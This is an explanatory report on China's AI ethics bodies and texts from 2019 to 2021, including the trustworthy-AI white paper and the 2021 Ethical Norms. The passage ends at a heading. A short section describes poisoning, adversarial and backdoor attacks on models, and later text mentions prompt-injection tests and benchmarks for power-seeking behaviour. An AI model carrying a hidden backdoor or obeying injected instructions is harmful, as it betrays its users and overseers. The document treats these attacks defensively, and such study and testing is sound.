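# China's AI ethics institutions and trustworthy-AI work, 2020 to 2021

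## What had China built for AI ethics by 2020, and what did Tsinghua's new institute add?

China's policy on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) began as part of an industrial plan. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set out to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and promised laws and ethical norms along with research programmes and output targets. A government expert committee, a Beijing research academy and an industry alliance each published principles in 2019. These principles were general, and over the next two years Chinese institutions tried to make them more practical. Tsinghua University in Beijing founded an Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) in 2020. In July 2021 a state think tank and a company laboratory published a white paper on trustworthy AI, and in September 2021 the government's expert committee issued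 a code of conduct, the Ethical Norms for New Generation AI.

### The 2017 plan and the bodies behind it

The State Council set dates for its promise, as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) of the plan shows. (DigiChina, now at Stanford University, translates Chinese technology policy.) By 2020 China was to have initial ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas of AI. By 2025 it was to have initial laws and the ability to assess and control the security of AI systems. By 2030 it was to have a more complete body of law and ethical norms. The economic goals were much more exact, with a core AI industry worth over 150 billion yuan in 2020 and over 1 trillion in 2030. The ethics goals had no figures or named statutes against which to check progress.

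The State Council titled the relevant passage "Develop laws, regulations, and ethical norms that promote the development of AI", so promoting AI was one purpose of the rules from the start. It called for research on civil and criminal liability, privacy and property; a system of traceability and accountability; and a code of conduct for people who design AI products. It wanted early safety rules for self-driving cars and service robots. It also wanted think tanks to study major AI questions and China to take an active part in global AI governance, two aims that I-AIIG later served.

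Four state bodies with quite different powers recur in this history. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) runs national research programmes and houses the plan's implementation office; it has most influence over the researchers it funds. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees industry and telecommunications and shapes technical standards for companies. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank and testing body under MIIT, with no power to impose penalties. Its experts often set out the ministry's view and contribute to legislation, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and it has evaluated AI systems as a third party since 2018. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator and main online censorship office, can issue binding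 rules, as it later did for algorithms, and can keep a generative AI product off the market.

Much of what MOST's experts and CAICT produced in these years was soft law, guidance that an authority issues without legal penalties for ignoring it. It can still have effects, for instance if a ministry considers it when awarding research funding or a regulator later copies it into binding rules.

### The principles of 2019

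MOST set up the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee (the governance committee; translations of its name vary) in February 2019 to address legal and ethical questions about AI. Its chair was Xue Lan, a professor of science and technology policy at Tsinghua. On 17 June 2019 the committee published eight principles, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) gives in full:

- Harmony and friendliness: AI should serve human well-being and respect human rights, and nobody should misuse it.
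- Fairness and justice: developers should remove bias from data, algorithms and products.
- Inclusivity and sharing: the benefits should reach poorer regions and disadvantaged groups, without data or platform monopolies.
- Respect for privacy: people should know how others use their data, have a choice about it and be able to withdraw permission.
- Security and controllability: systems should become more transparent, reliable and, gradually, auditable.
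- Shared responsibility: developers, users and beneficiaries should each answer for their part, and people should receive notice of risks.
- Open collaboration: disciplines, organisations and countries should work together and seek a broad consensus on rules.
- Agile governance: those who govern AI should keep adjusting their methods and study the risks of more advanced systems in advance.

The committee called for an accountability mechanism under the heading of shared responsibility, but it named nobody to run one and attached no penalty to any of the eight points, so the principles were purely soft law. Some members expected more to follow, including Zeng Yi, who said more concrete measures would appear in the AI pilot zones in Beijing and Shanghai, according to Liu (2019) in *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*, a report for the state broadcaster CGTN. On the same occasion, Xue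 rejected the idea that lax regulation explained the speed of Chinese AI development and attributed that speed to the size of the economy and the country's innovation system.

Two other texts appeared within weeks of the committee's. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research organisation funded by the city government and MOST, released the Beijing AI Principles in May 2019. Peking University, Tsinghua and an industry body whose members included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent also took part. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* notes that the signatories went further than most on extreme risks by calling for continuous research on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most tasks) and superintelligence.

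The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a large association of companies and research institutions led by CAICT, drafted a "joint pledge" on self-discipline. The draft has 18 articles in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019). Signatories would promise, among other things, to ensure that people can promptly take over an AI system, to carry out ethical reviews of their own work, and to make principles such as explainability measurable. The last two ideas later became official projects, in the form of ethics review and testing. The draft had no procedure for handling complaints or expelling a member who broke the pledge. Its drafters invited members to "accept society's supervision" and left interpretation to the alliance.

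Besides lacking enforcement, the principles were hard to put into practice. Wu, Huang and Gong (2020), in *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China*, surveyed the technical means of doing so and found them immature. Engineers could test a neural network by attacking it with altered images, but they could not try every possible alteration. A mathematical proof that the network behaves as specified would cover them all, but no method of proof worked on networks of realistic size. Fairness was even harder because researchers had not agreed on a definition, so a company that wanted to follow the fairness principle would first have had to choose one. There were several, such as equal outcomes between groups or similar treatment of similar individuals, and researchers knew that some of them contradict one another.

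The 2017 plan called for initial ethical norms by 2020. Its wording was loose enough that the 2019 texts could count as those norms, though none of them gave an official the power to stop a product.

### An institute at Tsinghua

Tsinghua approved the new institute in April 2020 and reported its establishment in June. I-AIIG's *Overview* describes a university-level body that studies theoretical questions and policy needs in global AI governance. Its stated aims are to increase Tsinghua's influence among scholars and policymakers, and to supply China with ideas for its role in international AI governance. The second aim makes the institute more like a foreign-policy think tank than an ethics board, and it had no mandate to review research or products.

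Xue Lan became the institute's dean, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, became honorary dean. Andrew Chi-Chih Yao, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, became chair of the academic committee. Other members of that committee have included Gao Wen, who directs the government-funded Peng Cheng Lab, and Gong Ke, who co-wrote the 2020 survey of governance technology and was at the time president of the World Federation of Engineering Organizations. I-AIIG's *Academic Committee* page now also lists Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at Berkeley who has long warned about loss of control over AI.

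The most important fact for judging the institute is that Xue, who ran it, also chaired the committee that wrote the government's AI principles. The institute discussed those principles with foreigners, which gave visiting researchers and UN officials the advantage of talking to someone with direct access to MOST. Arguments from abroad could also reach the committee through Xue, though it is hard to tell from public records how often that happened.

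The same arrangement left the institute poorly placed to be an independent critic, because its dean would have been assessing his own committee's work. Chinese universities also have less room for such criticism. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites research by Fedasiuk and colleagues, who found that the Communist Party has extensive control over university administration, staffing and research priorities. The two bodies remained separate despite Xue's posts in both. The governance committee issued the norms, and the institute had no formal authority to do so.

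### The forums of 2020 and 2021

I-AIIG's most visible product in its first two years was an annual conference, the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum. The first forum took place on 18 and 19 December 2020, with the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) as its international supporter. It had 70 guests and more than 200 online participants, according to I-AIIG's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2020* page.

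The keynote speakers included the head of MOST's strategy and planning department, the head of the Foreign Ministry's department for international economic affairs and a deputy head of MIIT's science and technology department (Tsinghua University, 2020). A UN under-secretary-general and the secretary-general of the International Telecommunication Union also spoke. The foreign speakers included Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute; Kay Firth-Butterfield of the World Economic Forum; and Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute in London. The theme was cooperation after Covid-19, a natural choice in a year when governments had raised public concern by using AI for contact tracing and face recognition. The organisers published a white paper on the discussions, in Chinese and English, during the G20 summit of 2021.

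By the second forum, on 4 and 5 December 2021, the Chinese delegation had gained in rank. MOST and MIIT each sent a vice minister. Tsinghua University (2021) reported their speeches at some length:

- Li Meng of MOST wanted governance to be agile, so as to balance development with safety, and to share the benefits of AI among different groups.
- Xu Xiaolan of MIIT offered cooperation on "inclusive" norms and a larger Chinese contribution to international institutions.
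- Ma Shengkun, from the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, said that China had already issued ethical principles and norms for researchers, and he called for measures to regulate military uses of AI.
- Beate Trankmann of UNDP warned that human biases can enter AI systems, and argued that all countries should have a voice in the discussion.
- Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, for the UN, recalled that the Secretary-General had named AI as an area that might need more global regulation and had proposed a new international body for it.
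- Yao, speaking by video, wanted AI theorists to work on algorithms, computing power and the protection of privacy.

Ma's remark about norms for researchers came ten weeks after the governance committee issued the Ethical Norms, and it shows that a diplomat could cite such a document abroad as proof that China was acting. Otherwise the speeches were no more specific than the 2019 principles. In the university's account, no Chinese official proposed a commitment with a date or a way of checking it. The university also didn't name a speaker from CAC in its reports on either forum, although CAC had the strongest powers over the companies under discussion.

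### What the institute researched

Research from these years is harder to find than conference figures, such as the institute's count of 3 million views for the 2021 livestream. I-AIIG's *Research Reports* page has one substantial study from the period, an April 2021 report on how China used AI against Covid-19 and how the authorities coordinated that use. The other four titles at the top of the list are write-ups of forums and dialogues. The institute published a single annual report covering 2020 to 2022.

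Its staff also wrote journal articles. In July 2021 Xue and Jia Kai compared how different countries handle the ethical problems and security risks of AI and described Chinese practice. A month later Yu Zhen, Liang Zheng and Xue published a study of data and the rise of China's AI industry. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, which cites both, fairly classes the institute's research as non-technical and notes that some of it concerns the promotion of Chinese industry. I-AIIG therefore did not address the gaps in testing and verification that Wu, Huang and Gong had found. Although the institute has "international" in its name, much of this early work was about China itself, and may have been most useful to foreigners trying to understand Chinese policy.

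Diplomacy went on at the same time, partly through other channels. Fu Ying took part in unofficial talks on AI and security between Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution in Washington. On 17 December 2020, the day before the first forum opened, she and John Allen, then president of Brookings, published an article on how the United States and China could reduce the risks from AI. Such talks depend more on people than on institutions, which helps explain what happened next to the group around I-AIIG.

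### The China AI Safety and Development Association

From late 2023 Britain, the United States and other countries set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous capabilities. China had no official equivalent, and foreign governments were unsure whom to talk to. In February 2025, at an event alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris, Xue introduced the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) to fill this gap. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, he described it as a network of leading Chinese institutions and China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. Yao gave a keynote on the growth of technical safety teams in China. Fu became the association's main public spokesperson, and in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025) she complained that some countries were trying to shut down platforms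 for cooperation.

The association's first job is therefore to give foreign institutes a Chinese partner for talks on safety. Its own capacity is less clear. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* pointed out that it had announced no director at its launch and that its website named ten experts without giving their roles. The same analysis noted the word "development" in the association's remit, which sets it apart from its foreign counterparts. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* called it an all-star team with limited resources. The notable technical work that article described came from the Shanghai AI Lab, a government-funded research institute that used testing software from the British safety institute. CnAISDA does not license models. If the Chinese government wanted to block one on safety grounds, CAC would probably make the decision.

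I-AIIG has stuck to convening meetings, now with closer ties to the UN. It hosts a United Nations University (UNU) hub for ethical and responsible AI, which Tsinghua and UNU launched in 2026. In July of that year, it co-hosted an official side event at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

In 2026 Xue was still dean of the institute and chair of the national expert committee, and he also advises the State Council. That May he joined a discussion of advanced AI on Capitol Hill at the invitation of Senator Bernie Sanders. His views on risk had become more pointed than anything in the 2019 principles. In an interview with *People's Daily*, available in English in Pekingnology's *Let's Talk It Through* (2026), he sorted the risks into misuse, loss of control and AI's wider effects on society, and called loss of control the most concerning. He said humanity must keep ultimate control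 over AI systems. Asked whether a pause in development could work, Xue did not answer directly. He said the world must avoid reaching a stage where AI keeps improving itself without human engineers, to a level nobody could predict.

He had also grown more demanding about principles. In a speech translated in Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), Xue argued that AI needs supporting institutions, including rules on liability, auditing and certification, much as the car needed roads, driving licences and traffic law. With these in place, he said, fairness, transparency and explainability could become measurable, enforceable technical requirements "rather than slogans that exist only at the level of principle".

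## What did the 2021 white paper mean by trustworthy AI, and how was it to be tested?

CAICT was working on measurable requirements of this kind five years before Xue's speech. It set out its approach in the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), written with JD Explore Academy, a research unit of the e-commerce company JD. The paper came out during the World AI Conference in Shanghai, on 9 July according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated it into English. In the preface, CAICT and JD called turning abstract principles into products and practices an urgent task for industry.

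Tao Dacheng, the director of the JD unit, said at the conference that the first task was to find ways to quantify how stable, explainable, private and fair an AI system is (He, 2021, *More responsible, trustworthy technology called for*).

### Five risks and a Chinese term

CAICT and JD started from five risks: insecure algorithms can fail in use, many models are too opaque for people to check, skewed data can bias decisions, liability for a machine's mistake may be unclear, and personal data can leak. Wang Yuntao of CAICT later gave examples in *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices* (Wang, 2023), a set of slides for a United Nations trade body. In one, the company RealAI reportedly unlocked 19 phones with glasses designed to fool face recognition. In another, apps photographed users' whole bodies during face checks without notifying them.

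CAICT and JD Explore Academy traced the Chinese use of "trustworthy AI" to He Jifeng, a computer scientist and member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He Jifeng introduced the term in November 2017 at a Xiangshan Science Conference, one of a series of Chinese scientific meetings. The G20 did not endorse principles for trustworthy AI until June 2019, so the phrase did not reach China through the G20. The details of the 2021 framework, however, draw substantially on foreign texts.

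### The five characteristics

One of those texts was *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, a 2019 survey by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena. They collected 84 ethics documents from governments, companies and other organisations and counted their themes. CAICT and JD combined the most common themes with AIIA's own texts, including its pledge on self-discipline, and arrived at five characteristics. The table shows these alongside the survey's counts and the tests Wang later listed for the industry.

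| Characteristic | Rough meaning | Closest theme in the survey | Documents out of 84 | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable and controllable | The system withstands attacks and people can take over | Avoiding harm, including security | 60 | Security and robustness |
| Transparent and explainable | People can understand how it reaches decisions | Transparency | 73 | Reproducibility |
| Data protection | It does not expose personal data | Privacy | 47 | Compliance review of data collection, use and storage |
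| Clear responsibilities | Someone answers for the results | Responsibility | 60 | Traceability |
| Diversity and tolerance | It serves different groups fairly | Justice and fairness | 68 | Fairness |

The counts measure how widely organisations endorsed a theme in writing, but they don't measure how much harm each problem does. Privacy came last of the five, although misuse of personal data was one of the most common complaints about Chinese apps. Freedom and autonomy appeared in 34 of the documents and dignity in 13, but neither became a separate characteristic.

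Matt Sheehan, an American analyst of Chinese technology policy, compared the framework with Western ones a month after its release. In MacroPolo's *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (2021), he found that it matched one by the consulting firm Deloitte almost exactly and was close to the definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). He took this to mean that foreign debates were reaching Chinese policymakers and thought outsiders could influence them through these debates, though he doubted this would curb the worst abuses.

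Sheehan was right that the wording is similar, but a list drawn largely from international documents was likely to resemble them. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that China and the West would apply the ideas in the same way. The five characteristics also mostly describe how well a system works. A police face-recognition network could be accurate, secure, well documented and equally reliable for every ethnic group, and still be used for a purpose that would violate the OECD's principles on human rights.

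### Stability and explainability

CAICT and JD Explore Academy named one supporting technology each for stability, explainability, privacy and fairness. Responsibility was the only characteristic without one, since it depends mostly on records, contracts and law.

Stability here means resistance to deliberate interference. The white paper covers three kinds of attack:

- In a poisoning attack, someone slips misleading examples into the training data. Fake reviews, for instance, can distort what a shopping site recommends.
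- In an adversarial attack, someone leaves the model alone and alters what it sees. A few stickers on a road sign can make a self-driving car misread it.
- In a backdoor attack, someone trains the model to react to a hidden trigger. It behaves normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary tests are likely to miss the problem. Companies that build on other people's models are especially exposed.

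Developers can filter suspicious data before training, which helps against poisoning and some backdoors. They can also train a model on adversarial examples so it learns to classify them correctly. Such training works best against the kinds of attack the developers included, and Wu, Huang and Gong had already pointed out that testers cannot try every alteration.

Explainability was the least mature of the four. Engineers could highlight the parts of an image that most affected a decision, use a simple model to approximate a complex one near a single case, or estimate which training examples had influenced a result. Each method gives a partial view, and an explanation that a user finds convincing may still misdescribe the model. That makes explainability hard to certify, because a tester has to check both whether people understand the explanation and whether it is true.

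### Federated learning

For privacy, CAICT and JD relied mainly on federated learning and differential privacy. Federated learning lets many people's devices train a shared model without handing over their raw data. Suppose a company wants to predict the next word that people will type on their phones:

1. The company's server sends the current model to each phone.
2. Each phone uses its owner's messages to calculate how the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, should change to improve its predictions. This set of proposed changes is the gradient.
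3. The phones send their gradients to the server and keep the messages.
4. The server combines the gradients, usually by averaging them, and returns the result.
5. Each phone updates its copy of the model, and the process starts again.

CAICT and JD Explore Academy admitted that private data can still leak from federated learning. A gradient depends on the data used to compute it, so an attacker who obtains one can search for messages or images that would have produced it, and can sometimes recover something close to the originals. Federated learning reduces the amount of personal data held in one place, but it does not guarantee a limit on what an attacker can learn.

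### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, does offer a numerical guarantee. It requires the result of an analysis to be almost equally likely whether or not the analysis includes any one person's data.

Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record, and a procedure M that adds some randomness to its results. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S,

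Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Epsilon (ε) is the limit on privacy loss. At zero, the result reveals nothing about the individual or anything useful about the group. Larger values allow more accurate results but weaken privacy.

Randomised response, an old survey method, is a good example, though not one from the white paper. A researcher asks people whether they have ever cheated on their taxes. Each person secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads or "no" for tails, whatever the truth. Each answer therefore has a three in four chance of being true (1/2 + 1/4).

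Someone who has cheated says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who has not says it with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. A "yes" is some evidence that the person cheated, but anyone who gave that answer can plausibly say it was due to the coin.

The researcher can still estimate the total. If a share p of the group has cheated, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. With 400 "yes" answers from 1,000 people, p is about 30%. But asking the same people again with fresh coin tosses weakens the protection, because the ratio can then reach 9 and ε doubles to about 2.2.

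Differential privacy can also be combined with federated learning, by adding noise to each phone's gradient before the gradient is sent. This usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. Of all the properties in the white paper, this one comes closest to what Tao wanted, because a tester can ask for the value of ε and check the calculation. Knowing only that a company uses differential privacy tells a tester very little, since a large enough ε gives almost no protection.

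### Fairness

CAICT and JD blamed unfair results partly on unbalanced data. If one group supplies few of the examples, a model can score well on average while making many mistakes about that group. Developers can rebalance the data before training, penalise unfair results during training, or adjust the decisions afterwards.

All three depend on the choice of a fairness measure, which Wu and colleagues had found unsettled. The white paper distinguishes fairness between individuals from fairness between groups. A lender that approves equal shares of two groups could pass a test of group fairness but fail a test of individual fairness.

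A team at JD discussed the technical problems at greater length in *Trustworthy AI*, a survey published in ACM Computing Surveys. They covered eight properties, adding generalisation (whether a model works on data unlike its training data) and reproducibility, among others. They also gave engineers specific measures for each stage of a system's life, from data collection through development to monitoring after release.

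### Duties for companies and the industry

CAICT and JD Explore Academy wanted companies to set up a team responsible for trustworthiness and to involve it from the start. At the design stage, staff would review a planned system against a list of requirements. During development, they would test it and keep training logs so that investigators could later trace a fault to its source. Once the system was in use, the company would monitor it, make sure people could take over, and provide a one-button shutdown. Two months later, the Ethical Norms included a similar duty of human control.

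A shutdown button is enough for a shopping recommendation system, but a car on a motorway or a monitor in a hospital also needs a safe way to stop.

Wang showed in 2023 how such duties could apply to particular products. A company that recommends videos would keep reviewable records of what users did and what its system recommended, and would give users a way to complain. A company that makes synthetic video would add a visible label for viewers and a hidden watermark to help regulators trace the source. An inspector could check for these measures, which makes them more useful than a general promise of transparency.

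The industry as a whole was to write common standards, arrange third-party tests and develop insurance for AI products. Insurance would compensate people harmed by a system. It could also give companies a financial reason to be careful, provided insurers had good enough test results to charge more for riskier systems. CAICT and JD also wanted more legislation, but they could not impose any of this themselves. The OECD's policy database lists the *White Paper on Trustworthy AI* as non-binding.

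### The passage on artificial general intelligence

CAICT and JD Explore Academy recommended early research on how to make artificial general intelligence systems trustworthy. The English summary on Georgetown's page misleadingly describes this recommendation as "taking a cautious approach to research on artificial general intelligence".

Caution about research suggests doing less of it or going more slowly. Early work on trustworthiness is an extra line of research, which a laboratory could pursue while building general AI as fast as it liked. The passage is therefore good evidence that people at a state think tank took trustworthiness seriously in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, but poor evidence that they wanted to restrain development.

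### The first tests, 2020 to 2022

Testing began before the white paper. In 2020 AIIA assessed 16 commercial AI systems from 11 companies. In April 2021 CAICT opened an official "Trustworthy AI Evaluation" programme and invited companies to submit products, MacroPolo reported. The first certificates for face-recognition systems followed that November, according to Sheehan's *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored* (2022). In March 2022 CAICT added a data compliance assessment for mobile apps that use face recognition, described in Trivium China's *Watching the face watchers* (2022).

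It is unclear what the testers measured in the 2020 and 2021 rounds. Sheehan reported the face-recognition certificates but not the criteria, the scores or the number of failures. Wang's 2023 list shows what CAICT thought the industry should test, but the earlier rounds may not have covered all of it. Without the criteria, a buyer could not have known whether a certified system would resist a trick like RealAI's glasses. Sheehan had expected the first evaluations to be crude, because researchers had not settled what many of the concepts meant, but he thought the evaluations could improve with time.

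### Testing in 2025 and 2026

CAICT's later tests of language models are better documented. It launched an AI safety benchmark in April 2024, and AIIA helped recruit companies for it. The first version had categories called "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity", according to *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* in ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. So three years after the white paper, CAICT was testing for some of the behaviour that worries people about more general systems.

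At the end of 2024 it tested seven language models and nine models that handle both images and text against attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material a model reads. In ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, Ding judged this the most regularly updated of three Chinese safety benchmarks, but thought its scope had shrunk because a May 2025 update covered only hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact). He withdrew that criticism in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* after finding detailed tests of models that write code.

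In those tests, from July 2025, CAICT rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It judged one to be a "controllable" risk, three low risk, nine medium and two high. In a separate test with the financial technology company Ant Group, it found sensitive content in 6% of the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model produced before its answers. CAICT also reported that a Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke it.

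These results are much more informative than a certificate, and some are unflattering to leading Chinese companies. But ChinAI notes that CAICT anonymised most of what it reported, so customers often can't tell which product did badly. For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish results. The tests cover products including smartphones, coding models and platforms for building large models.

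CAICT has also used the "Trustworthy AI" label for qualities that have little to do with the original risks. In June 2026 it gave Huawei Cloud one of its first certificates for "high-quality token services". Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models process and that providers commonly charge for. The performance standard required an output of at least 55 tokens a second, a first token within 0.9 seconds, and 99.9% of requests completed, according to *华为云MaaS获信通院高质量Token服务首批认证* (2026), a promotional article on the portal China.com (中华网). The assessment had 24 indicators in six groups, including one for trustworthiness and others for speed, user experience and billing. Business customers would want to know these things, but they are little help in judging whether the model is fair or safe.

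### Who benefits from a certificate?

Sheehan worried in 2022 that certification could become "a form of bureaucratic rent seeking", in which an agency uses its position to extract fees or influence. He gave no evidence that this had happened.

CAICT can gain from making tests necessary, because it both helps to write policy and offers the tests. Its *产品服务导册* (2021), a catalogue of services from the same month as the white paper, advertised testing, certification and consulting. CAICT also reported there that it had taken a leading part in drafting 17 national-level and 112 ministry-level documents. But if it were interested only in fees, it would have had little reason to rate two models high-risk. Publishing its criteria, prices and failure rates would do most to show whether it acts on this incentive.

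On 19 November 2026, CAICT's AI institute warned that some organisations were falsely using CAICT's name to offer assessments of AI data quality, as The Paper (澎湃新闻) reported in *中国信通院人工智能研究所：个别机构假借名义开展AI数据质量评估技术服务* (2026).

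## What do the Ethical Norms of September 2021 ask, and of whom?

The governance committee published the Ethical Norms on 25 September 2021 at the Zhongguancun Forum, a large technology conference in Beijing. It wrote them for almost everyone who deals with AI, including government departments, whereas CAICT and JD had written mainly for companies two months earlier. In an interview about the release, Xue Lan said the text would give companies a fairly clear standard and officials a useful guide. He chose the forum because he expected the most publicity there.

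### Drafting and scope

The committee researched the subject, wrote a draft and asked for opinions, according to *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), translated by Georgetown's CSET. In its announcement, MOST mentioned public concern about privacy, bias and fairness, but did not say whom the committee consulted or what it changed as a result.

Article 2 divides work on AI into four activities:

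- Management is planning strategy, making and carrying out policies, laws and technical standards, allocating resources, and supervising.
- Research and development runs from basic science to finished products.
- Supply is producing, operating and selling AI products and services.
- Use is buying, consuming and operating them.

The definition of "management" mostly describes the work of ministries and regulators, not that of company executives. "Use" includes both a hospital that buys a diagnostic system and a patient who relies on it. An organisation can have duties under several headings.

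### The six basic norms

Article 3 sets six norms for all four activities:

1. Human well-being: respect human rights, put the public interest first and follow national or regional ethics.
2. Fairness: share the benefits of AI, help vulnerable groups and offer them alternatives where necessary.
3. Privacy and security: handle personal information lawfully and respect people's right to know and consent.
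4. Control and trustworthiness: let people decide for themselves, refuse an AI service, leave an interaction or halt a system at any time.
5. Responsibility: treat humans as finally responsible, and do not evade investigation.
6. Ethical literacy: learn about AI ethics, and neither underestimate nor exaggerate the risks.

The public interest can conflict with people's privacy and freedom. A city might defend a network of face-recognition cameras as serving the public interest, while residents object that it invades their privacy. The committee gave the public interest priority in the first norm but did not explain how much privacy or freedom people should give up for it.

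### The eighteen specific norms

Five articles concern management. One of them, Article 7, is about the misuse of official power, which was unusual for a Chinese AI text of the time. Those who manage AI must define the limits of their powers, set conditions and procedures for using them, and respect people's privacy, freedom, dignity and safety. The committee also banned the improper use of power against people's rights but did not define "improper", so police reading Article 7 could not tell whether they need permission to search face-recognition records.

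Under Article 8, managers should monitor and assess risks systematically and build an early-warning system. Under the other three articles, they should keep adjusting their methods without chasing quick results (Article 5), set an example (Article 6), and listen to everyone affected (Article 9).

Four articles apply to developers. They should review their own work (Article 10), improve the quality of their data (Article 11) and make systems safer and more transparent (Article 12). Article 13, on bias, is the most specific. Under it, developers should strengthen ethics review (assessment of a project by a committee) while they collect data and design algorithms, and consider people's differing needs, but they need only "strive" for fair results.

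The four articles for suppliers come closest to ordinary consumer and competition law:

- Article 14 forbids companies to use data or platform monopolies to disrupt competition. This suited the government's campaign against the power of large internet companies, as Shen noted in *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time*, a report in the South China Morning Post.
- Article 15 forbids the sale of products that fall below quality standards.
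- Article 16 requires suppliers to tell users clearly that a product uses AI, and to label what it can and cannot do. They must also give people a simple way to opt out of the AI mode.
- Article 17 asks for emergency procedures and plans to compensate people for losses. Suppliers should also stand ready to help others intervene lawfully in a system.

The last five articles are for users, who should evaluate a product before using it (18), respect other people's right not to use AI (19) and learn the skills to operate it safely (22). Under Article 21, users should also report security flaws and gaps in the law, which could help regulators who lag behind the technology. Article 20 contains the firmest prohibitions. Nobody may use AI to engage in illegal activities, to endanger national security, public safety or safety at work, or to harm the public interest. Using cloned voices to commit fraud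 clearly breaks this rule, but "harm to the public interest" is much vaguer, and officials could stretch it to cover many uses they dislike.

In *AI Ethics*, Kaushik (2021) criticised the committee for leaving terms such as "other related institutions" undefined, and expected disputes over how the privacy norm fits with China's new Personal Information Protection Law. Both points are reasonable. Kaushik also called the drafting loose and hurried, but based this partly on a poor translation. Kaushik quoted Article 5 as telling planners to "rush for quick success", when the Chinese text tells them not to.

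### How the norms would apply to a loan

Suppose a software company develops a system that scores loan applicants, a second company sells it, and a bank uses it to decide who may borrow.

The developer should check that the data are accurate and complete, make the scores explainable, and put the project through ethics review. If most of the past borrowers in the data lived in cities, reviewers should check whether the system can score farmers fairly.

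The seller should test the product, describe its limits and prepare for failures. It might warn the bank that the scores are unreliable for people with no credit history. It should also have a plan for compensating applicants who are wrongly refused because of a software fault.

The bank counts as a user because it buys and operates the system. It should evaluate the product before relying on it, train its staff and report any faults. It also supplies a service to its customers, so under Article 16 it should tell applicants about the AI and offer them a way to avoid it. The financial regulator, as a manager, should watch for risks across the banking system and follow proper procedures when it intervenes.

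The division of labour so far is sensible, but the bank could follow all of this and still not know whether its lending was fair. It might approve 60% of applicants from cities and 45% of those from villages. That gap might reflect real differences in income or poor data about villagers. The committee did not specify a measure of fairness, an acceptable gap, an error rate, a deadline for answering complaints or a level of compensation.

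Article 13 also applies only to data collection and algorithm development. If the bank itself caused the gap by choosing a high cut-off score, its only guidance would be the general norm of fairness and a duty to consider people's interests.

The opt-out is just as uncertain, because an applicant who asks for a human decision might get a loan officer who looks at the same score. Article 3 gives "humans" the right to halt a system but does not specify which humans. Presumably, a rejected applicant cannot shut down the bank's software for everyone else. The norm on responsibility at least stops the bank from blaming the software, but the three companies would still have to work out which of them should pay.

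### Changes since the 2019 principles

The committee described the Ethical Norms as a more detailed way to implement its earlier principles. Much of the content carried over, but some differences are substantial.

| Subject | 2019 principles | Ethical Norms |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Eliminate it | Avoid it, using ethics review |
| Transparency | Gradually make AI auditable and traceable | The same, and also verifiable and predictable |
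| Monopoly | Avoid data and platform monopolies | Do not use them to disrupt competition |
| Leaving or stopping AI | Withdraw permission to use personal data | Also leave an interaction or halt a system at any time |
| Responsibility | Developers, users and others share it | They share it, with humans finally responsible |
| Ethical literacy | General education about AI | A basic norm for everyone |
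| Duties on managers | General advice on agile governance | Five articles |
| More advanced AI | Keep studying its future risks | No explicit mention |

The right to leave or stop a system is the most useful addition for ordinary people, because they could ask a company for it. The committee also used 人权, the standard term for human rights, in 2021, whereas the 2019 principles used 人类权益, roughly "the rights and interests of humanity". English readers would miss this change because both DigiChina and the official-style English version translate the 2019 term as "human rights".

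The omission of advanced AI is harder to explain, because the committee knew about the subject. One of its members, Zeng Yi, had led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, which covered advanced AI (International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, 2019). The committee may have thought that Article 8, on potential risks in general, was enough, or that a code of conduct should cover only products people already used.

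Rebecca Arcesati of the German think tank MERICS told Shen that the Chinese state was thinking seriously about long-term changes, "from social alienation to existential risks", and called its thinking "remarkably forward-looking". That may be true of the officials involved, but it describes the 2019 principles better than the Ethical Norms.

### "Human control" in Chinese and English

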